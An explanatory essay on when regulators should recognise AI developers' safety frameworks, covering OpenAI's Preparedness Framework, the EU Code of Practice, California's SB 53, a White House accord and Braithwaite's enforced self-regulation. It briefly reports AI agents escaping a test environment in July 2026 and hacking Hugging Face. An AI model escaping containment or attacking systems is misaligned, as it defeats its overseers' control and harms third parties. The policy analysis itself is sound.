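# When regulators should recognise industry self-regulation, including AI developers' safety frameworks

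## Private safety rules and the regulator's question

Self-regulation is when businesses, alone or together, write rules for their own conduct and usually monitor and enforce those rules themselves. American stockbrokers, chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and British newspapers have all done it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have also done it by writing developer safety frameworks, documents that state how each company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Companies give these frameworks different names, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

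A government can leave existing private rules alone, override them with public rules, or recognise them. Recognition means giving private rules official standing, for instance by treating a company that follows an approved code as compliant with the law, or by making a company's own promises enforceable against it. In co-regulation, private rules operate under a statute, and a public authority can approve, reject or replace them. Some laws now require AI developers to publish a safety framework, but that requirement alone is not co-regulation, because the company still decides what the framework says.

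### How a framework works

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework as a conditional commitment, in which the developer promises in advance to take named safety measures if a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous capability. A typical framework runs from a named risk to a threshold, an evaluation, a required safeguard and a decision on release. OpenAI went through much of this sequence in public in the summer of 2026, with a model named Astra.

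OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when they open a new route with no ready precedent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of frameworks by a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the thresholds for biology and chemistry. At High, the model can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. At Critical, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention once connected to laboratory tools.

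In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that after several days of internal evaluations and assessments by experts, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, OpenAI classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September. It concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

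That finding brings heavier duties. A High model needs security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises this rule as a halt to development until safeguards and security meet the Critical standard. The company also undertakes not to release a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and it announced stronger safeguards for this purpose with Astra. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models behind the thresholds, but OpenAI's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the nonprofit and a panel of experts, urges OpenAI to remove that power.

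Under the framework, OpenAI defined Critical, ran the evaluations, judged the results and chose the safeguards. It may have judged well, but an outsider trying to check has to start from what the company chose to publish.

Other developers build the sequence differently. Bengio and colleagues report that Nvidia gives each model a risk score from one to five. A business unit leader must approve a model that scores four, and an independent committee must approve one that scores five. Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example of such a committee. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tied the thresholds in its 2025 framework to scores on public benchmarks, while Microsoft preferred qualitative descriptions because they leave more flexibility. Some frameworks omit a step. In METR's December 2025 count, nine of twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds and nine stated conditions for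 halting a deployment, but only eight contained both. Several developers have since rewritten their frameworks.

### From one company to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed with a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, and four more joined later. Each company voluntarily pledged to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks.

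The pledge seems to have had some effect on when developers published. The version dates collected in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) show that the Korean company Naver published its safety framework in June 2024 and the American start-up Magic in July. Seven more developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI) then published between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the next AI summit, in Paris. Some might have published anyway, but seven in a fortnight is unlikely to be a coincidence.

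That made twelve developers, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. The number has not changed for a year and a half, though developers have kept revising their existing documents. A December 2025 copy of METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the remaining eight signatories. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

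In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at three serious developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. A regulator that relied on frameworks alone would have nothing to recognise at these companies.

### One company's rules and collective schemes

A scheme is a set of private rules and whatever body monitors and enforces them. In some sectors that body is large. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation with its own examiners, writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to evaluate its members' plants.

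A developer's safety framework binds only the company that wrote it, and the people who apply it work for the company it is meant to restrain. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of five large developers and found that they often assign responsibility to a named officer or group inside the firm. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided with the chief executive whether certain measures were sufficient and shared plans with the board and a separate trust. Google assigned responsibility to a safety council, and Microsoft to its executive officers.

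Most of the self-regulatory schemes that regulators have recognised in other sectors are collective, while most AI developers' frameworks are the work of one company, which limits every comparison between them. A collective body can compare its members, and it can fine or expel one and carry on, but a company that breaks its own framework would have to punish itself. Collective rules also bind competitors at the same time, whereas a strict framework at one developer leaves its rivals free to be lax. However, an industry body needs terms that its members will accept, and the least careful members may hold out for weak ones. A single developer can go further than its competitors if it wants to. Where collective bodies in finance or nuclear power have disciplined their members, the lesson applies to an AI developer only if somebody compares it with other developers and penalises it for breaches.

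AI companies have taken some steps towards common rules. Many companies agreed to the same text in the Seoul commitments, but each then wrote its own framework. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen companies in China, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed joint commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess the safety of models before making them public and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

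In the latest proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI developers to share safety standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press article of 1 December. The standards would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a set threshold. No body yet exists to put the standards into practice, and the two men leave open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play.

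### The regulator's problem

Policymakers have limited access to information about how AI developers test and monitor their models, according to Bengio and colleagues. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to replicate themselves and to attack computer systems, but did not publicly disclose the evaluations.

Even a published number may be of little use to an outsider. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, as one basis for its proposed thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that the values OpenAI has released come from its internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. A regulator that wrote thresholds without the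 developers' help would have to guess at much of this.

Developers can also revise rules faster than most institutions. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and the International Electrotechnical Commission does so every three to twelve. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and by Zhu's dates five of those came out between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of this speed is necessary. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates back to 2023, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the same thresholds had been in a statute, a legislature would have had to act to change them.

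Lenient rules, however, are profitable. OpenAI says that it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that it did so at a competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards (InfoCom again). A developer is aware of such disadvantages when it sets a threshold, and it can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. Even people who sincerely want a safe model may find a borderline test result more reassuring when a product launch depends on it.

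So a regulator that writes its own rules risks getting them wrong or letting them go out of date, while one that adopts the developers' rules risks favouring the developers' interests. How serious the second risk is depends on the arrangement, and four questions cover most of the relevant factors.

A regulator can give a rule legal weight only if it is definite enough for an outsider to tell when a company has broken it. OpenAI's general definition of Critical turns on a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a given model poses one. It also matters which document the regulator is reading. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the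 foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

If only a company's own staff check whether it follows its rules, a regulator that recognises those rules is relying on the company's word. Bengio and colleagues found that no standardised external audits exist, and that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because the frameworks are recent and public information is scarce.

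A sanction is credible if a company expects to suffer it for breaking the rules and to lose more from it than it gains from the breach. A developer in a close race may gain a great deal from an early release, so a penalty that would deter a brokerage firm might do little to deter the developer.

A public backstop is a regulator's power to step in with its own rules or penalties when a private scheme fails. Governments already have some powers over AI models that don't depend on the developers' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when Anthropic released a model named Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days under an export-control directive, citing national security. An emergency order like this can stop a release, but to take over the routine work of a failed scheme, a regulator needs legal authority that it did not give up when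 it recognised the scheme, and staff who understand the models.

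## What recognition gives a company in law

Recognition ranges from a minister praising a code to a statute that lets an industry body write binding rules. In between, a private rule can count as evidence in court, serve as an accepted way to show compliance with the law, or create a safe harbour that protects companies that follow the rule. The stronger the legal effect, the less power the regulator keeps to correct a bad rule, so it should ask more of a scheme before granting stronger recognition.

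### One framework under five kinds of recognition

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company will not release it until outside experts have tried to get past its safeguards. One of its models reaches that threshold. The company hires two experts, gives them two days, and releases the model when they fail to get past the safeguards. A month later a user does, and people are hurt. The company kept its promise, but the promise was weak because it set no minimum for the testing.

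If the government had only endorsed the framework, the company's legal position would be unchanged. Officials would be embarrassed, and some customers may have trusted the company more than they should have.

Under a stronger kind of recognition, the framework counts as evidence in court. When the victims sue, the company can point to the experts' clean report, and the victims can reply that two days was absurdly short. The court decides how much care was reasonable and may find that the framework required less. The framework can also be evidence against the company. If it had skipped the experts altogether, the victims could have used the framework to show that the company knew what care required.

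Suppose a statute requires developers to keep severe risks low, and the regulator accepts this framework as a way of showing compliance. The company no longer has to build a case from scratch, because the regulator will mostly ask whether it did what it promised. But the statutory duty remains, and the regulator can still conclude that a two-day test did not meet it.

Under a safe harbour the regulator loses that option. The law treats the company as compliant because it followed an approved scheme, even if everyone now agrees that the testing was too short. The regulator can require longer tests in future, but it can't penalise the company for this release. American law on children's online privacy contains safe harbours of this kind.

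If a developer had delegated power, its rule about outside experts would also bind other developers, even those that never agreed to it. A legislature seems very unlikely to give one AI developer this power over its rivals. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority has such power over American brokers, but it is a collective body under a public supervisor.

The framework has the same flaw in all five cases, but who can correct it, and when, differs. A court that treats the framework as evidence can correct the flaw in the case where it did harm. Under a safe harbour, the flaw can be corrected only for later cases, which is a serious drawback when the first could involve mass casualties. Delegation applies a weak rule to the whole industry.

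The conditions for recognition should depend on its legal effect. An endorsement may require only that the text is public and the praise accurate. A court needs a rule definite enough that it can tell whether the company followed it. Before a regulator accepts a framework as a way of showing compliance, it should compare the contents with the statutory duty and make sure it will hear about breaches. A safe harbour should require advance approval of the contents, independent checks on whether the company follows them, and a power to withdraw approval. A body that makes rules for others should meet all these conditions and be subject to a public authority that can reject its rules and hear appeals.

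However, the legal effect of recognition is only a rough guide to its practical effect. A legislature may decide it doesn't need to act because a regulator has endorsed a scheme, and that could matter more than any rule of evidence. An accepted way of showing compliance can become close to a safe harbour if the regulator has too few staff to check whether companies actually comply. So a regulator should set its conditions by what recognition will do in practice, even where its formal legal effect is small.

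### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The signatories agreed to four layers of control, in wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces at length:

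- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unexpectedly.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
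- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of all these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no legal effect. It creates no federal requirement or penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, according to the National Law Review. The signatories did not specify who counts as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, whether anyone outside the company will see the results, or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The imagined developer with its two-day test could have signed the accord and complied with it.

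On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that signed the accord and set dates for follow-up, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but there is still no penalty for missing one.

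The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That makes the report due around the start of February 2027. For now the accord is an endorsement that requires fairly little of either side. The main risk is that Congress treats it as a reason to delay legislation.

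### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 also requires providers of the few most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to assess and manage severe risks. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply it.

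The AI Office, part of the European Commission, encourages and facilitates the drafting of a code under Article 56, whose text appears in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and they must publish their assessment. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules. The companies therefore negotiated under the threat of government rules, which the signatories of the White House accord have not faced.

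The Code is also less of a private instrument than a developer's own framework. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting and considered more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. MediaLaws objects that AI companies had dedicated workshops with the drafters while civil society groups and academics did not. If that is right, the industry had better access than anyone else to the people who wrote its rules.

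The experts finished in July 2025, and on 1 August the Commission issued an opinion that the Code was adequate. It noted that the Code had no key performance indicators, which Article 56 mentions as a way to measure progress, but accepted the omission because the rules were so new. The AI Board made its own assessment, and according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), both bodies have confirmed the Code as "an adequate voluntary tool". This means that a company can meet its duties under the Act by following the Code. The judgement is about the Code's text, so it doesn't establish whether any given company follows it.

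The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the company adheres to it. A company that has just signed and hasn't yet put every measure in place can expect the AI Office to assume good faith and help. Signatories can leave the Code at any time. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for example by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

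Lawyers disagree about how much protection this gives. MediaLaws says signing gives a "presumption of compliance", which would oblige the AI Office to prove a breach. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) warns that the Code does not provide legal certainty. The warning fits the text better. According to the summary at artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the Code's objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. That wording could still allow a presumption that the AI Office can rebut, but Article 56 contains no presumption, and the Commission refers only to relying on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

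The Code is therefore an accepted way of showing compliance, but a signatory that ran a two-day test could still be in breach of Article 55. The AI Office might not pursue such a case. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable against new models only in August 2026, and they become enforceable against existing models a year later. If the AI Office checks only adherence to the Code and rarely asks whether the measures worked, signatories will have something close to a safe harbour, even though the law does not grant one.

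Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, are not on the Commission's list.

The Commission could go further and approve the Code by an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would give it "general validity within the Union". The Commission would have to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of member states votes on the draft. The Code's standing would then rest on law instead of an opinion. "General validity" also suggests that the Code would count across the whole EU market, not just for the companies that signed it, though Article 56 does not specify what a company that never signed would have to do. In September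 2026 the Commission's page still described the Code as a voluntary tool.

### Enforced self-regulation

The private rules discussed so far mainly help the company that follows them. A government can also make it an offence for a company to break its own rules. The criminologist John Braithwaite built a complete model on this idea in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). He wanted to avoid the delay and rigidity of detailed government rules without naively trusting companies to police themselves.

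In Braithwaite's model, the government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lenient, and citizens' groups can comment before it decides. The legislature limits the agency's discretion by setting minimum standards that every company's rules must meet. For coal mining, Braithwaite suggests that the legislature could direct the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.

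The company then pays for its own compliance group, which inspects the business and must be independent of the people it inspects. Government inspectors spend most of their effort checking that the group is independent and tough, partly by looking at how many offenders the company has disciplined. The group's routine reports stay confidential so that its members can be frank. But if managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking the approved rules is also punishable by law. Small firms that can't afford a compliance group remain under ordinary government inspection.

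Braithwaite found parts of this scheme in American law, but not all of them together. Mine operators, for example, wrote their own plans for supporting the roof, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for not following the company's approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking privately written rules.

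Once the government has approved a company's own specifications, a court can hold the company to them even where a looser standard would satisfy the general law. In a case against Chrysler, the carmaker had broken specifications that it had submitted to get permission to sell its vehicles. It argued that the vehicles' emissions were still within the federal limits, but the court upheld the penalties.

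The rules on oil spills are the nearest parallel to current AI law. Companies that stored or distributed oil had to write a plan for preventing and handling spills, and faced daily civil penalties for departing from it. The Environmental Protection Agency issued guidelines for the plans, but it reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred. Otherwise a professional engineer certified that the plan followed good practice. The government was enforcing rules it had never approved, and Braithwaite noted that this went beyond his own proposal.

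### State laws that hold developers to their frameworks

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, does roughly for AI what those rules did for oil. It applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's archived text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.

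Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification.

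The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report a critical safety incident within fifteen days of discovering it. It must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though it isn't liable for a reasonable statement made in good faith that turns out to be wrong. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks these rules or its own framework for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

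No authority approves what the framework contains. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the statute's definitions, but neither can reject a framework. The Attorney General could presumably sue over a framework that left out one of the ten required topics. But a developer satisfies the statute by describing "how" it approaches each topic, even if the approach is lax. Unlike the oil companies, it also doesn't need an engineer's certificate.

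The imagined developer would probably not have broken the law. It promised to use outside experts and did so, so it complied with its framework, however brief the test. If it had skipped the experts, it would have broken the law. Precise, demanding promises are easier to break, so SB 53 gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer vague ones. Publication discourages vagueness, since a company has to justify a weaker version in public. Braithwaite's model deals with the problem directly by letting the agency reject lenient rules.

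SB 53 also has a milder version of Braithwaite's compliance director. A developer may not retaliate against employees who handle critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with quarterly reports to officers and directors. SB 53 doesn't require the employees to report, whereas Braithwaite would have made it a crime for the compliance director not to.

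A developer gets almost no legal protection in return for complying with SB 53. The act's duties add to those under other laws, and complying with them does not relieve a company of any other obligation. California could be undemanding about what a framework contains because it gave up none of its power to act on other grounds.

The statute can also make some of the White House accord's promises binding. The promises of an outside auditor and a board committee remain voluntary unless a signatory writes them into its California framework, in which case it must comply with them. Enforcement therefore depends on which documents count as the framework. For example, California can enforce the stricter practices in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only if they are part of the framework that the statute covers.

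New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have also passed laws on AI developers' safety frameworks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's proposal for federal law, counts three states with such laws and finds that all three require developers to publish frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate.

ARI would fill the gap by separating the technical question of whether a company follows its framework from the policy question of whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Accredited private examiners could eventually help to answer the technical question, but the government would never delegate the policy question. Combined with penalties, this comes close to Braithwaite's model, except that federal examiners would do much of the work he gave to the company's own inspectors.

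### OpenAI's equivalence proposal

While SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI asked California for a much stronger kind of recognition. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter to Governor Newsom dated 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). Under his proposal, the state would treat a developer as compliant if it had either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU Code, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane gave the example of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for capabilities that bear on national security.

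Lehane argued mainly against duplication. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU Code, which already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If two governments want the same information about the same model, a second set of forms costs money without making anyone safer. If their rules conflict, the company may be unable to follow both. Lehane also argued that national bodies can run tests that a state can't, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise, and that equivalence would reward developers for working with those bodies. He added that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors, which were unlikely to follow them.

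*The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025), a critique published while the bill was before the legislature, accuses Lehane of confusing harmonisation with substitution. Harmonising rules means aligning definitions and cutting repeated paperwork while each government keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, compliance with one set of rules counts as compliance with another, and the second government loses that power. The critique concedes that California shouldn't run its own tests on classified biological threats. But a state doesn't need secret information to make companies publish their safety rules, to collect incident reports or to protect whistleblowers.

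The duties were also unequal. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the EU Code mostly requires companies to inform regulators and customers and leaves public disclosure optional, whereas SB 53 requires it. An agreement with CAISI was voluntary, tailored to one company and focused on national security, and California could not enforce it. A developer could have satisfied OpenAI's test without fulfilling several of the bill's aims.

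Another weakness of the test was that it depended on whether a company had signed the EU Code. A company can sign the Code, fall short of it for a while if the Commission tolerates this, and withdraw at any time. Even full adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance in the EU. California would therefore have given more weight to signing the Code than the EU gives to following it. OpenAI was asking for a safe harbour on conditions that would barely justify the weaker legal effect of an accepted way of showing compliance.

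Federal arrangements can be even harder for a state to compare with its own law, because the state may not be able to read the terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies together to end confusion about how the most capable models are regulated, and that the government kept the resulting rulebook private.

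The worry about duplication was still reasonable, and SB 53 as enacted addresses it for one duty, reporting critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules avoids filing the same report twice, because California treats it as compliant to the extent that it meets those rules. If it fails to meet them, it also violates California law, which the state can still enforce. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rules stop qualifying.

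OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026, a month after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it asked California to add duties to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that could not afford them.

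### Federal pre-emption

OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have had California defer voluntarily. Congress could force it to do so through pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A federal agency might therefore displace parts of SB 53 for one company without an act of Congress. The White House accord does not displace SB 53 in either way, because it is not a law and, according to the National Law Review, is not legally binding.

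Newsom presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Proposals for federal legislation multiplied in June 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", in which federal law would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposite parties, had a draft Great American AI Act. After the September accord, the National Law Review still described federal legislation as a future possibility, and the state laws remain in force until Congress passes something.

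How much recognition a developer gets will depend on the terms of any pre-emption. If a federal statute copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, companies would have one set of duties, but still nobody would approve their frameworks, and no state could require approval. ARI proposes a narrower rule, under which compliance with federal law would satisfy any state requirement that is no stricter, and states could still require more.

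## The argument for relying on an industry's own rules

A regulator that gives legal weight to private rules expects the industry to control its dangers at least as well as officials could. The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. The industry knows its hazards better than the state does.
2. Its members share an interest in preventing accidents.
3. The industry can hold each member to that interest.
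4. The regulator can tell whether the industry is doing so.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. Companies may understand a hazard but have no reason to reduce it, or they may all want it reduced but be unable to make a careless competitor change. If the regulator can't see what the industry is doing, it can't tell a sound scheme from a sham. American nuclear power probably comes closest to meeting all four. Frontier AI does well on knowledge and much worse on the other three.

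### What the industry knows

To judge a model's risks, an outsider needs details of its training data, training methods and safety tests. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that companies keep these details secret, or that the details exist only as know-how among the staff. A government could demand the documents, but it would still need people who can interpret them, and public salaries and hiring rules make such people hard to recruit and keep.

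However, a developer can know more than the government and still not know enough. OpenAI had better information about its AI agents than anyone else, but its safeguards failed to stop about 1,200 of them from escaping their test environment in the July 2026 incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first verifiable case of a big developer losing control of a model it was testing.

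The industry's better knowledge is a good reason for a regulator to consult it. But the regulator can borrow a company's engineers and still write the rules itself. Before it leaves the rules to the companies, it needs some reason to think the companies will use their knowledge to protect the public.

### Shared reputation and free riders

An accident at one company can hurt all the others, so every developer benefits when its competitors are careful. After a disaster, customers may distrust the whole technology, and legislators may restrict careful and careless companies alike. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the reputation of the entire industry.

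But a company can enjoy that benefit without being careful itself. Suppose each of an industry's ten firms decides whether to follow a safety rule that would cost it $6 million a year. Each firm that follows the rule makes an industry-wide scandal a little less likely, which is worth $2 million to every firm, including the one following the rule. The table gives one firm's annual gain or loss, in millions of dollars.

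| Other firms that follow the rule | This firm follows it | This firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 |

If all ten firms follow the rule, each receives $20 million in benefits and pays $6 million, for a net gain of $14 million. If none does, each gets nothing, so all ten would prefer that everyone comply. But each firm is $4 million better off ignoring the rule, whatever the others do, because it saves $6 million and loses only the $2 million it would have gained from its own compliance. If every firm reasons this way, the scheme collapses. A firm that ignores the rule while the others follow it is called a free rider.

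So a regulator learns little from an executive's sincere wish for a safer industry, because the executive in the example can want everyone to follow the rule and still have a financial reason to break it. A penalty of more than $4 million would remove that reason if the firm were sure to pay it. The firm would also follow the rule, even if nobody else did, if its own compliance were worth $7 million to it instead of $2 million.

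Trout observes that companies already have a strong commercial reason to do some safety work, such as stopping chatbots from inventing facts, because a more reliable product wins customers. That reason is weaker for preventing rare catastrophes, because most of the harm would fall on other people and customers can't easily see that a company has made one less likely. Trout concludes that developers neglect research on these risks while they race for market share. He works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, but the distinction between the two kinds of safety work doesn't depend on that remedy.

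Competition also makes free riding more tempting. If a firm that skips the rule can release its product earlier and win $10 million of business from its rivals, its gain from breaking the rule rises from $4 million to $14 million. Thomas reports that OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release, and that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He says competition left Anthropic no choice. His evidence is the company's own explanation, which is not enough to show that, but it is what we would expect from the game.

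### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Joseph Rees called his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* states that utilities supported INPO because they recognised that the actions of any one utility affect all the others.

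INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the inspections as intrusive and focused on performance. The industry helps to draft the standards, but INPO sets them, and it aims for excellence rather than compliance with the legal minimum. INPO's board consists of the industry's chief executives and other senior executives. The inspectors report to the chief executive of the company they have inspected, so a plant manager can't easily hide a bad result.

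In the 1980s INPO also gave each plant a confidential rating, with 5 as the lowest. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to speak frankly to inspectors, but it keeps the public from learning which plants are badly run.

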